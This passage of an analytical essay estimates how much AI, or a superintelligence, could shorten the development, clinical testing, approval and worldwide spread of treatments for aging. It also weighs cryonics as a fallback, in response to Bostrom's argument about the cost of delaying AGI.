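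A few days later, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen questioned whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had worked on the system for four years without publishing, had been sharing its research with Claude, and thought that Anthropic's finding matched its own. Anthropic denied that Claude had taken the idea from the team.

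The dispute affects both who deserves credit and how much we can learn from the result about what AI can discover. If the agents worked only from public DNA data, they did in a day what had occupied a group of specialists for years. We learn much less if information from the Danish team somehow reached the agents. A group at Stanford University independently described a similar but distinct system, which makes it more plausible that someone could find this one from public data. It also suggests that human scientists would have published something like it soon anyway.

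So far, the results closest to helping patients have come from narrow systems, while general models have done best at searching, reading and analyzing data. This doesn't prove that narrow systems are better for medicine. Insilico named rentosertib as a drug candidate in early 2021, when general models were of little use to biologists. A drug that a general model designed this year would still be years away from a large trial.

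### The Vienna study of research speed

In August 2025, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, mostly at the Medical University of Vienna, tried to estimate how much general-purpose AI could speed up biomedical research as a whole. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, they divided a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. Eight are mainly mental work, and the ninth, carrying out the experiments, is physical. They collected 20 estimates from 16 publications of how much AI or automation had sped up particular tasks.

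Most estimates for ordinary uses of AI were below a threefold speedup, so the researchers chose a factor of two for current systems. Estimates for a few highly automated systems were much higher. One program wrote an encyclopedia-style article in eight minutes, a task that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. An automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person who needs half a day for each. The researchers used results like these to choose factors of 100 for mental work and 25 for physical work with highly advanced future AI.

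These larger factors are best read as guesses about what might be possible. People tend to publish their most impressive results, and many of the systems were fast because they handled many samples at once, which doesn't make any single experiment finish sooner. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that some comparisons were with people working by hand, when a modern automated laboratory would have been a fairer baseline.

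Their formula for the length of a project is simple:

total time = (time that AI can shorten ÷ speed-up) + time that nothing can shorten

They applied it to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which are spent waiting for cells or animals to grow. The table shows how many months the project would take.

| | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work 2× | Laboratory work 25× |
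|---|---|---|---|
| Mental work as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Mental work 2× | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Mental work 100× | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Today's AI would make the project nearly twice as fast. The most advanced AI and robots would make it ten times as fast, which matches Amodei's figure. Highly capable AI without better robots would make it only about three times as fast, because people would still have to do a year of laboratory work. In the fastest case, waiting for living things to grow would take up 83% of the remaining time.

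Three months is also a short wait for research on aging. If a three-year project included two years of waiting for mice to grow old and die, it would still take two years even if everything else were instant.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about the larger factors. Most thought them much too high for the core scientific work. All seven who answered about designing experiments said so, as did seven of the eight for carrying them out and seven of the eight for coming up with hypotheses. They were more willing to believe in large gains for paperwork. Four of seven found the estimate plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight for writing up the results.

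The researchers based their answers on projects they had led, which took six years on average. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time." Another had to wait three months after a treatment to see what happened. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit on progress, and six called it a major or crucial one.

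Eight people is a small sample, and scientists may underestimate how well a machine could do their own jobs. But they may be right about the waiting, because it doesn't depend on how clever the scientist is.

### How much the slow steps matter

Suppose a drug development program takes ten years, and five of those years are spent on steps that nothing can shorten. If AI made the rest of the work twice as fast, the program would take seven and a half years. At 100 times as fast, it would take just over five. However fast AI made that work, it couldn't cut the total by more than half.

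For a single program like this, a tool that only doubled the speed of the work would provide half the benefit that any superintelligence could. The gap would grow if programs had to build on one another. Four in a row would take 30 years with the tool and 20 with infinite speed.

Insilico spent about a year and a half discovering rentosertib with AI, and more than five more years passed before the largest trial began. If regulators approve the drug in 2029 or 2030, the whole process will have taken ten or eleven years. Hebenstreit and colleagues put the usual time for discovery at five or six years or more, so AI may have saved around four of the fourteen or fifteen years the process would otherwise have taken. If a superintelligence had designed the same drug in an afternoon, patients would get it only about a year and a half sooner.

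This calculation assumes that a faster researcher would follow the same steps and end up with the same drug. Hebenstreit and colleagues left out the possibility of replacing experiments with simulations because they thought it too hard to predict. A superintelligence might find a reliable way to do that, or choose targets so well that far fewer drugs failed. Either would help much more than designing molecules faster, and today's AI tools have achieved the least in these two areas.

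## How long testing and approval take

AI has helped chemists design drugs faster, but companies still have to test the drugs in people, which usually takes about ten years. A treatment for aging could take even longer to test, because a drug that slows aging at first hardly changes anyone's chance of dying.

### The usual path to approval

BIO, a biotechnology trade group, and two data companies studied thousands of drug programs active between 2011 and 2020. Drugs that won approval took an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase I, and only about 8% of those that entered Phase I were approved. The table adds rough figures for the earlier stages. The discovery time comes from Hebenstreit and colleagues, and the success rates before Phase I come from a 2010 estimate by Eli Lilly researchers.

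| Stage | Purpose | Typical time | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Choose a target and design a molecule | 5 to 6 years | About half |
| Animal tests | Look for serious harm | 1 to 2 years | About two-thirds |
| Phase I | Test safety in a few people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Look for a benefit in patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Confirm the benefit in many patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
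| Review | Regulators check the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% |

Phase II has the lowest success rate of any stage. Estimates of that rate vary, and some are near 40%, partly because researchers differ in how they count drugs that companies drop for commercial reasons.

Companies can keep failures from making patients wait longer by testing many drugs at once. At the usual success rate, 28 drugs with independent chances would give about a 90% chance of at least one approval. But the chances might not be independent for aging drugs. If the drugs all relied on the same mistaken theory of what drives aging, they would probably all fail, and researchers would have to start again.

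Patients spend only part of these ten years taking the drug. Insilico plans to treat each patient in its large rentosertib trial for one year, but the trial's leader expects approval to take three or four years. Recruiting patients, analyzing the results and getting permission take up much of the rest. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average waits of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks although reviewers spent about six hours on each round.

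Governments can shorten some of these waits without AI. In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a new type of cholesterol pill from Merck. In *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill*, Fidler (2026) credits the quick decision to a controversial voucher program that a former FDA commissioner set up. But even an instant decision would save only about an eighth of the ten and a half years that testing and approval usually take.

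### Why slower aging is hard to detect

Suppose doctors test a drug that halves the rate of aging in 70-year-olds. As in the earlier illustration, an untreated person's yearly risk of death is 2.2% at age 70 and rises by about 9% a year. The treated group's risk rises about half as fast.

Both groups start the trial with the same risk of dying. By the end of the fifth year, the treated group's risk is about 20% lower. Over the whole five years, about 130 of every 1,000 untreated people die, compared with 116 of every 1,000 treated people, a reduction of only about 11%.

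In a small trial, chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the two groups are equal in size, a standard approximation gives the number of deaths they need:

deaths = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln r)²

Here r is the treated group's death rate divided by the untreated group's. It averages about 0.888 over the five years, so the trial needs about 2,200 deaths. Since about 12.3% of participants die in that time, it needs about 18,000 people.

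The approximation treats r as constant, although it falls from 1 to 0.8 during the trial. Researchers could use about a quarter fewer people if they gave more weight to later deaths. But the calculation also assumes that everyone keeps taking the drug. If one person in five stopped at the start, the trial would need about 28,000 people. It would need even more if the volunteers were healthier than average, as they usually are, because fewer of them would die.

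A trial of this size is expensive but possible. WTOP News' *The GLP-1 Effect* (2026) describes SELECT, which enrolled more than 17,000 adults in 41 countries to test whether semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, protects the heart. Testing younger people would be much harder, because the same five-year trial in 40-year-olds would need about 250,000 participants.

A treatment that reversed aging would show its effect far sooner. If it gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 60-year-olds, their risk of dying would immediately fall by about 60%. The table shows roughly how many people each kind of trial would need.

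| Length of trial | Drug that halves the rate of aging | Treatment that takes ten years off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 million | 2,400 |
| 3 years | 91,000 | 750 |
| 5 years | 18,000 | 420 |
| 10 years | 1,900 | 180 |

The formula is less accurate when the effect is large and the trial is small, and a real treatment might take months to work. But the columns differ so much that more accurate figures wouldn't change the conclusion.

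A short trial could still miss serious harm. If the treatment gave cancer to one patient in 500 within a year, a trial with 1,200 treated people would probably include only two or three extra cases. Doctors might not notice them among the cancers that 70-year-olds get anyway.

### Approval for a disease instead

Companies that want to treat aging also face a legal problem. Mondaq's *The Eyes Have It* explains that the FDA doesn't consider aging a disease that a drug can treat, and hasn't accepted any measure of biological age in place of a benefit that patients would notice. The European Medicines Agency doesn't recognize aging as a reason for treatment either, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

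"There is no anti-aging endpoint," says the investor Sergey Jakimov (Buntz 2026, *Longevity biotech learned to speak pharma's language. Now the field is maturing*). Companies therefore choose a disease that regulators already recognize. Life Biosciences chose eye diseases for its reprogramming treatment, and Insilico chose lung fibrosis.

A treatment for aging could still reach patients fairly quickly if it is first approved for another use, because American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for other purposes. Straight Arrow News' *Could GLP-1 drugs become the first longevity medications?* reports that some already do, including Nir Barzilai, a leading aging researcher at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. But doctors who prescribe a drug this way don't know whether it slows aging, and they may give it to healthy people for whom the side effects outweigh any benefit.

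### Aging clocks and other substitutes for survival

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome that matters. A company can win approval for a cholesterol drug by showing that it lowers LDL cholesterol, because earlier trials found that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks. If an aging clock were equally reliable, researchers could test a drug for aging in months.

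But a measurement can predict death without being a good surrogate. People with more HDL, often called "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so Pfizer developed a drug called torcetrapib to raise it. It raised HDL a great deal, but Pfizer stopped its large trial in 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than on the placebo. A drug could similarly lower someone's apparent age without helping them live longer.

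Clocks also don't directly measure how well someone's body works. *Peakspan* (Zhavoronkov and Wilczok, 2025) points out that most only indicate whether a person looks younger or older than their actual age. Zhavoronkov and Wilczok propose clocks that would estimate how far each organ has declined from its best. They define "peakspan" as the period when a person keeps at least 90% of their peak performance at some function, and calculate that a healthy 50-year-old is already past it for most functions. They hope such clocks could reveal small changes in the rate of decline within two or three years. But doctors would need to know how well a 70-year-old's lungs and kidneys worked at 25, and few people have those records.

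The US government is now funding a search for a surrogate. In February, ARPA-H awarded $144 million to seven teams through a program called PROSPR (Leslie 2026, *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging*). John Newman, a doctor on one of the teams, says researchers are looking for "the blood pressure of aging." His team wants a score that predicts death, hospitalization and the onset of several diseases over the next 20 years.

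To fully validate such a score, researchers need long trials of treatments that also change how long people live. Barzilai's team hopes to save time by searching data and tissue samples from past trials of four existing drugs and calorie restriction. But they may not find a reliable signal if none of these treatments slowed anyone's aging much.

Another option is to measure what people can do. A PROSPR team in San Antonio is preparing VITAL-H, a trial that will give 726 adults in their 60s rapamycin, semaglutide, the diabetes drug dapagliflozin or a placebo for three years. According to Texas Public Radio's *San Antonio's Barshop Institute to test three approved drugs for slowing aging* (2026), the researchers will track "intrinsic capacity", a World Health Organization framework that covers abilities such as movement, thinking, sight and hearing. With about 180 people per group, they should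 expect fewer than ten deaths in each, far too few to compare survival.

Inc. Russia reports that an expert group connected with ARPA-H sent the FDA recommendations in May 2026 for using intrinsic capacity in trials. The FDA hasn't accepted this measure as sufficient evidence for approving a drug for aging. Intrinsic capacity has an advantage over a blood test, since a 70-year-old who can walk farther and think faster has benefited even if she doesn't live any longer. But semaglutide might help an overweight person walk farther simply through weight loss, so that improvement alone wouldn't show that the drug slowed aging.

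### Counting several diseases together

Researchers can count serious illnesses as well as deaths. If the two together were three times as common as deaths alone, and the drug delayed both equally, the five-year trial for 70-year-olds would need about 7,000 people instead of 18,000.

The proposed Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) trial would test whether metformin, a diabetes drug, delays diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia. The American Federation for Aging Research's *The TAME Trial* describes a plan to follow more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years at 14 research centers. The researchers chose metformin, which doctors have used for more than 60 years, because it is safe and cheap.

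Metformin's low price has also made the trial hard to fund. Any company can make the drug, so none could expect to earn back the trial's cost. Steven Austad recalls in Michigan Public (2024) that the FDA was receptive when he and other researchers proposed the trial in 2015. *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* reports that by 2019 the agency had accepted the design and Barzilai had secured much of the money. MedPath's *A cheap drug may slow down aging* puts the total cost at $45 million to $70 million. Leslie reports that the trial never started because the researchers couldn't raise enough, and the federation is still appealing for donors on its website.

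If TAME had begun in 2016, it would probably have had results by about 2022. A donor could have prevented this delay with $70 million, a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend in a year.

Metformin might not have worked in TAME. Live Well News' *Lifestyle cut chronic disease. Metformin did not* (2026) describes a follow-up of 1,173 people about two decades after they joined a trial to prevent diabetes. Those assigned to change their diet and exercise had accumulated less chronic illness than the placebo group, but those assigned to metformin had not. Metformin also did not lengthen life in the most rigorous mouse tests. Even if the drug had failed, regulators and companies could have learned from TAME how to run a trial for aging.

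If a trial counts several diseases together, a drug that prevented many heart attacks but did nothing else could lower the total and look like a treatment for aging. Researchers would have to check that the drug delayed several unrelated diseases, which would require more patients or more time.

### Conditional approval for dogs

Veterinary medicine already has a faster route. Congress created conditional approval for some animal drugs in 2004 and expanded it in 2018, according to GAO, its audit agency. A company must fully prove that a drug is safe, but at first needs to show only a "reasonable expectation" that it works. The FDA then lets the company sell the drug for one year, renewable up to four times, while the company gathers the rest of the evidence. If the company doesn't win full approval within five years, it loses the right to sell the drug.

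Loyal is using this route for LOY-002, a daily pill meant to extend the lives of dogs aged ten or older. In February 2025, the FDA accepted the company's case that the pill had a reasonable expectation of effectiveness. Loyal (2026) announced in January that the agency had also accepted its safety evidence. The company must still show that it can manufacture the pill reliably. It once hoped for conditional approval in 2026 but now expects to apply in 2027. ConsumerAffairs' *A pill to help dogs live longer moves closer to FDA approval* reports that vets can't yet prescribe the drug.

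Loyal is testing LOY-002 against a placebo in more than 1,300 dogs at 70 clinics, in what it calls the largest veterinary trial ever. The trial will last up to four years, and in *What is FDA conditional approval?*, Halioua expects the results in 2029. She founded Loyal about six years before the January announcement, so the company will have taken roughly nine years to learn whether its drug extends life in dogs, which age several times as fast as humans. Loyal also spent more than four years on an effectiveness file of over 2,300 pages for LOY-001, an earlier drug for large dogs.

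Conditional approval can lead to full approval. SkeptVet's *FDA, XCA, RXE* lists Laverdia, a drug for dogs with cancer, among the drugs that became available through conditional approval, and Anivive Lifesciences (2026) announced Laverdia's full approval in June. But the law that allows conditional approval for drugs like Loyal's sets a deadline of October 1, 2028, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §360ccc*. Loyal could miss it if the drug is delayed much longer, unless Congress extends the deadline.

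This route isn't available for human drugs. The FDA allows accelerated approval for serious human diseases when a surrogate measure is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but this doesn't help aging drugs while the agency has no accepted surrogate for aging and doesn't treat aging as a disease. The nonprofit Kitalys Institute has drafted a bill, the THRIVE Act of 2026, that would create several levels of evidence for drugs that extend healthy life. Inc. Russia notes that Congress may never pass it.

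Even if it does, early approval carries two risks. People might take a useless drug for years, and fewer would agree to risk getting a placebo in a trial when they could buy the drug. Loyal avoided the second by enrolling all the dogs in its trial before it could sell the pill.

### Simulated patients and looser rules

Some researchers want to replace part of the placebo group with a computer model that predicts what would have happened to each patient without treatment. A perfect model would reduce the five-year trial of slower aging from 18,000 people to about 4,800, all of them treated.

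It would still take five years, and the model would have to be extremely accurate. If the model overestimated the death rate of untreated people by 11 or 12%, a useless drug would appear to halve the rate of aging. This could easily happen, because people who volunteer for trials tend to be healthier than the patients whose records the model was trained on.

In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a safer method, in which researchers use a model's predictions to get more precise results from an ordinary randomized trial. The placebo group can then be smaller, but the trial still needs one. Regulators accept comparisons with patients outside the trial mainly for rare and deadly diseases, where the usual outcome is well known and a good treatment produces an obvious change.

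Patients could also go where the rules are looser. Since 2014, Japan has let companies sell some cell and gene therapies based on early evidence that they probably work. A 2025 Montana law lets licensed clinics offer drugs that have passed only Phase I. In Próspera, a semi-autonomous zone on a Honduran island, a company has sold an unproven gene therapy meant to build muscle.

These places could give people a treatment years before the FDA approved it. That could be a reasonable gamble for an 80-year-old who may die before a trial ends. But clinics that treat paying customers without a comparison group learn little about whether a treatment has small benefits. Two of the therapies that Japan approved early left the market in 2024 after further studies failed to confirm that they worked. Looser rules would help most with a treatment so powerful that doctors could see its effects without a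 large trial.

### Delays that superintelligence could remove

Much of the delay in testing drugs comes from work that AI tools could probably speed up. They can already help companies write applications, find suitable patients and analyze results. Governments would have to allow this, but they would have to allow it for a superintelligence too.

Superintelligence could help more by choosing drugs that work, which AI tools haven't clearly managed so far. If nine out of ten drugs succeeded in Phase II, companies might plan the final trial before the earlier ones ended.

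A superintelligence's largest advantage would probably be making a stronger treatment. If it found only a drug that halved the rate of aging, the trial would be as slow as if a human scientist had found the drug. But if it found a way to make 70-year-olds ten years younger, a trial could show a large effect on deaths within a year. AI tools would have the same advantage if they helped scientists find such a treatment, since the length of the final trial depends more on the treatment's strength than on who found it.

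A superintelligence might also replace trials with an accurate simulation. Regulators couldn't check the simulation's long-term predictions without waiting, but they might reasonably trust it sooner if it had correctly predicted the results of hundreds of shorter trials. That would still leave some doubt about harms that take 20 years to appear.

### Fast, middle and slow timelines

Combining these figures gives three rough timelines, in years. Each starts when scientists have a good idea of what to change in the body, which they may not yet have for aging.

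| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a drug candidate | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Test it in animals | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Early trials in people | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Large trial | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Review | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5.5 | 12 | 22 |

The fast timeline assumes a treatment that clearly reverses aging in old people. Researchers follow about 2,400 of them for a year, and spend another year recruiting them and analyzing the results. The timeline also assumes that regulators cooperate closely and accept that they will learn about long-term harms only after approval.

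In the middle timeline, scientists use AI to design a drug about as quickly as Insilico designed rentosertib. The final trial lasts three years, like VITAL-H, and recruitment and analysis add another year. This timeline is possible only if regulators accept better physical and mental function as a reason for approval, or if the company seeks approval to treat a disease instead.

The slow timeline assumes that a drug only slows aging, that AI helps little, and that regulators require evidence about survival. The large trial follows about 18,000 people for five years, and recruitment and analysis take another three.

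AI tools could make the middle timeline realistic, but they couldn't make regulators accept a measure of function. Their acceptance depends mainly on what PROSPR finds and what the FDA and Congress decide. Andrew Brack, who manages PROSPR, told Leslie that the field will look substantially different in five years. Daniel Belsky, who studies aging at Columbia University, told Straight Arrow News that scientists may need five to ten years to say definitively that an existing drug acts on aging and will give people longer healthy lives.

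The totals also depend on the drug working. If it failed in the large trial and nobody had another one ready, the middle timeline could stretch from 12 years to more than 20. Companies could avoid much of this delay by testing many different treatments at once, but someone would have to pay for the trials, and researchers still haven't found the money for TAME.

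## How many people alive today would live to receive treatment

If scientists already knew what to change in the body, patients could have a drug before 2050 even on the slow timeline. But scientists may not find that out for decades, so the number of people a treatment could save depends partly on how many are still alive when it becomes available.

### Survivors by date

About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, according to United Nations projections. Anyone who is at least 24 in 2050, 49 in 2075 or 74 in 2100 was already alive in 2026. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* breaks the projections down by age, so we can use them to estimate how many people alive today will still be alive in those years.

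About 6.5 billion people, or 78% of those alive now, would still be alive in 2050. Population Institute's *8 billion population projections* (2025) gives a world population of 9.6 billion that year, and Liu's *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (2024) gives 3.25 billion people under 25. The estimate subtracts the second figure from the first and adds back the 24-year-olds, who have already been born.

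We can use the Gompertz law to make a rough projection for later dates and separate age groups. We assume that the worldwide death rate at age 40 is 0.002, that b is 0.09 as before, and that death rates at every age fall by 1% a year. We then calculate the share of people in each of Visic's age groups who would live to each date without any treatment for aging.

| Age now | People now | Alive in 2040 | Alive in 2050 | Alive in 2075 | Alive in 2100 |
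|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 2.67 billion | Over 99% | 99% | 91% | 52% |
| 20 to 39 | 2.43 billion | 98% | 94% | 59% | 5% |
| 40 to 59 | 1.94 billion | 87% | 69% | 9% | 0% |
| 60 to 79 | 1.09 billion | 50% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 and over | 0.17 billion | 6% | Under 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone | 8.30 billion | 88% | 78% | 49% | 18% |

The projection matches the UN total for 2050 to within about 1%. It gives about 2.1 billion people over 65 in 2075, close to the 2.2 billion the UN expects by the late 2070s. It slightly overestimates how many young children in poor countries will survive, because the Gompertz law leaves out most of the causes of their deaths.

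The number of people who would die during each year of delay rises as today's population gets older. Between 2050 and 2075, an average of about 97 million people now alive would die each year, compared with 62 million people who die each year now. For people in their sixties and seventies, the next 25 years matter most, because half of them would live to 2040 but fewer than one in five to 2050.

The survivors would also be older, so slowing their aging would add fewer years. Half of them would be over 42 in 2040, over 49 in 2050, over 65 in 2075 and over 82 in 2100. On the same assumptions, a drug that halved the rate of aging would give a survivor of median age about 23 extra years if it arrived in 2040, 18 in 2050, eight in 2075 and two in 2100.

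A treatment that came in 2075 or later would therefore have to reverse aging to give most of the remaining people a large gain. Adding 20 years to the life of a 65-year-old in 2075 would require lowering her death rate to that of someone about 22 years younger. For an 82-year-old in 2100, the same gain would require the death rate of someone about 25 years younger.

### From approval to wide use

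Young people have the most time to wait for a treatment, but they often live where new medicines arrive last. Visic gives a median age of 50 in Japan, 43 in Europe, 19.5 in Africa and 18 in Nigeria. Many of the people who could still benefit from a treatment in 2075 are now children in countries that can't afford most new drugs.

HIV treatment took about 20 years to reach half of the people with the virus. Doctors in rich countries began using effective drug combinations in 1996, and deaths from AIDS in the United States fell by nearly half the next year. At the end of 2003, about 400,000 people in developing countries were receiving treatment, roughly 7% of those who urgently needed it. A year's supply cost more than $10,000 in 2000. Competition from generic manufacturers eventually brought that below $50, and foreign donors paid for much of the treatment in the poorest countries. By the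 end of 2024, 77% of people with HIV were on treatment, according to the UN's AIDS program.

Statins, which lower cholesterol, spread more slowly even though they are cheap and easy to take. The first went on sale in 1987. Salim Yusuf and colleagues (2011) studied people in 17 countries who enrolled between 2003 and 2009. Among those with heart disease or a past stroke, 66.5% in the rich countries took a statin, compared with 3.3% in the poorest. Maja Marcus and colleagues (2022) found that about 22% of such patients took one across 41 low- and middle-income countries. A low price wasn't enough without a donor campaign like the one for HIV. Someone has to diagnose patients who feel well and persuade them to take a pill every day for life, and a drug for slowing aging would face the same problem.

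GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide show how quickly a popular treatment can spread in a rich country. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021. In a November 2025 survey by the health research group KFF, 12% of American adults said they were taking a GLP-1 drug. But the World Health Organization expected that by 2030 these drugs would reach fewer than 10% of the people worldwide who could benefit. Researchers estimated in 2024 that companies could make a month's supply of semaglutide for less than $5, so manufacturing cost isn't the main reason.

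Governments can move much faster in an emergency. By the end of 2021, a year after vaccination against COVID began, nearly 60% of the world's population had received at least one dose, but in the poorest countries fewer than 10% of people had.

Slow distribution could cause as many deaths as a long delay in research. If regulators approved a treatment in 2050 and coverage rose steadily from nobody to everyone over the next 20 years, about 900 million people now alive would die before the treatment reached them, at the death rates in the projection. If distribution took ten years instead, roughly half as many would die before receiving it.

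### A cheap pill or an expensive therapy

About 3.2 billion people are now 40 or older. Giving them all a pill priced at $50 a year would cost $160 billion a year, less than 2% of what the world spends on health. Most governments could probably afford that, especially if the pill also reduced the cost of treating heart disease and dementia.

Some of today's most advanced treatments cost far more. Casgevy, a therapy for sickle cell disease, has a list price of $2.2 million in the United States. Doctors collect a patient's stem cells, a factory edits the cells' genes, and the patient has chemotherapy to clear out bone marrow before receiving the edited cells. Nearly two years after the first approvals in late 2023, a few dozen patients had received it outside trials, although about eight million people have the disease. At $2 million per person, treating everyone over 40 would cost more than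 50 times the world's annual economic output.

A gene therapy injected directly into the body would avoid the cell factory, but treating the whole body would take an enormous amount of virus. Luxturna, an approved gene therapy for a form of blindness, uses 150 billion virus particles per eye. Zolgensma, which doctors give to infants with a muscle-wasting disease, uses 110 trillion per kilogram of body weight. At that dose, a 70-kilogram adult would need about 50,000 times as much virus as Luxturna uses per eye. Partial reprogramming might therefore become affordable for eyes long before it does for whole bodies. Patients also usually develop antibodies to the virus, which makes a second dose difficult.

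These prices would probably fall. At $10,000 per person, treating everyone over 40 during a 20-year campaign would cost $1.6 trillion a year, about a sixth of current health spending. A single treatment that lasted 20 years would also suit places with few doctors better than a daily pill. Much would depend on whether companies could make the therapy in large batches, as they make vaccines, or had to prepare it separately for each patient.

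### Whether only the rich would live longer

One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that its calculations assume everyone would live longer. The commenter argued that governments might withhold the treatments from other countries, or that a small elite might keep them for itself. The commenter calculated that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 40.00005. The correct figure is about 40.0005, which is still only about four extra hours per person.

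Bostrom's larger figures depend on wide access to treatment, as does any claim that AI tools would save most people now alive. A ban on superintelligence would not make therapies cheaper or improve clinics in poor countries.

Permanent exclusion seems less likely than a long delay. Companies usually earn more by selling a drug to millions of people than to a few thousand, and patents generally expire after 20 years. Voters would also put great pressure on any government that let them die of old age while their neighbors stayed young. But many people alive today would die during a long delay. If rich countries got a treatment in 2050 and poor ones in 2075, about 40% of the people in their twenties and thirties today would die before the later date, and probably more in poor countries, where death rates are higher.

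Superintelligence could widen or narrow access to treatment. If it made factories and medical robots very cheap, even a complicated therapy might reach everyone within a few years. Another commenter feared that a few powerful people would control the superintelligence and rule everyone else forever, in which case others would get treatment only if their rulers chose to provide it. If superintelligence were banned, poor patients could at least use the methods that won them HIV drugs, including protests, lawsuits, generic manufacturing and foreign aid.

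### Preserving the brain after death

Cryonics might preserve people who would die before a treatment arrives. Technicians begin cooling a patient soon after a doctor declares death. They replace the blood with chemicals that act like antifreeze, so that the tissue sets like glass instead of forming ice crystals, and store the body or head in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. Chemical reactions almost stop at that temperature, so the delay before revival could be a decade or several centuries.

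In a newer method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, technicians first pump a fixative through the brain's blood vessels. The fixative locks proteins in place within minutes, which gives the technicians time to add the antifreeze slowly. This method preserves fine structure very well, but the fixative chemically bonds the cells' machinery together, and nobody knows how to undo that. Some organizations use fixatives without freezing the brain, which makes storage cheaper.

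The best evidence for these methods is about how well they preserve the brain's structure. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit, offered prizes for preserving a mammal's whole brain so well that its connections could be traced under an electron microscope. Researchers won with a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018, using the aldehyde method both times. But they began while the animals were under anesthesia, so the brains never went without oxygen. Human patients have often been dead for minutes or hours when preservation begins, and the damage from that delay can prevent the chemicals from reaching every part of the brain.

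Evidence that frozen tissue can work again is more limited. Surgeons have transplanted rabbit and rat kidneys after cooling them below −130°C and rewarming them, and the kidneys kept the animals alive. Alexander German and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint that slices of mouse brain recovered electrical activity after similar treatment. Nobody has revived a whole mammal, or even a whole mammalian brain, from storage at these temperatures.

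Whether preserved structure is enough depends on how brains store memories and personality. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and about 70% agreed that long-term memories are kept mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could in theory recreate a working mind in a computer from a well-preserved brain. Two of the three researchers who ran the survey work for organizations that offer preservation, and neuroscientists interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. Even so, 40% is much higher than one would guess from how few people sign up for preservation.

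Several hundred people have been cryonically preserved since the first in 1967, and a few thousand more have made arrangements. Fewer than one in a million of the people who die each year are preserved. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 for its basic service, which doesn't include a team waiting at the bedside, while Alcor in Arizona charges more than $200,000 to preserve a whole body. Many customers pay through life insurance. Customers also have to trust an organization to look after their bodies for a very long time. At a cemetery in Chatsworth, California, nine bodies thawed in the 1970s after the money for maintaining them ran out.

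### Whether revival would need superintelligence

One way to revive a preserved person would be to repair the original body. Doctors would have to undo the damage from preservation, cure whatever killed the patient, and reverse aging. This would be harder than rejuvenating a living person, and most proposals rely on microscopic robots that nobody knows how to build.

The other way is to scan the brain and run a simulation of it. Parts of that work already suit narrow AI. In 2024, scientists published a complete map of the roughly 139,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. Software traced the neurons, and people corrected the tracing. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. A map also doesn't fully show how each connection behaves, so a simulation might need measurements that current microscopes can't make.

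The neuroscientists in the survey gave a median date of about 2125 for the first simulation of a human brain. That is too late for nearly everyone now alive, except perhaps people who are preserved. They could benefit even if human scientists with AI tools needed 300 years, provided that the storage lasted and civilization survived. Superintelligence would bring revival sooner and perhaps make it more likely, but we have no strong reason to think it is necessary.

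A strict ban might restrict the simulations themselves. In 2008 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg estimated that simulating a human brain as a network of simplified neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second. That would need about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed, far more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. Governments might allow such simulations under supervision, but they would worry about someone making a thousand copies of a brilliant scientist and running them at high speed.

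There is also a philosophical doubt about whether a person would survive being preserved and then simulated. If the simulation is only a copy of her, it does nothing for her, however happy the copy is. On a person-affecting view, the process therefore helps people alive today only if they would survive it.

### The exchange with Bostrom

Several readers complained that Bostrom's paper left out preservation. DaystarEld noted that cryonics "doesn't get so much as a mention", although the paper repeatedly counts the people who die while waiting. Another commenter pointed out that much of Bostrom's argument for accepting a risky launch also supports cryonics, which doesn't endanger anyone else. This commenter expected scientists to be able to upload minds within 50 years, and thought that would provide many of the benefits of AGI with few of the dangers.

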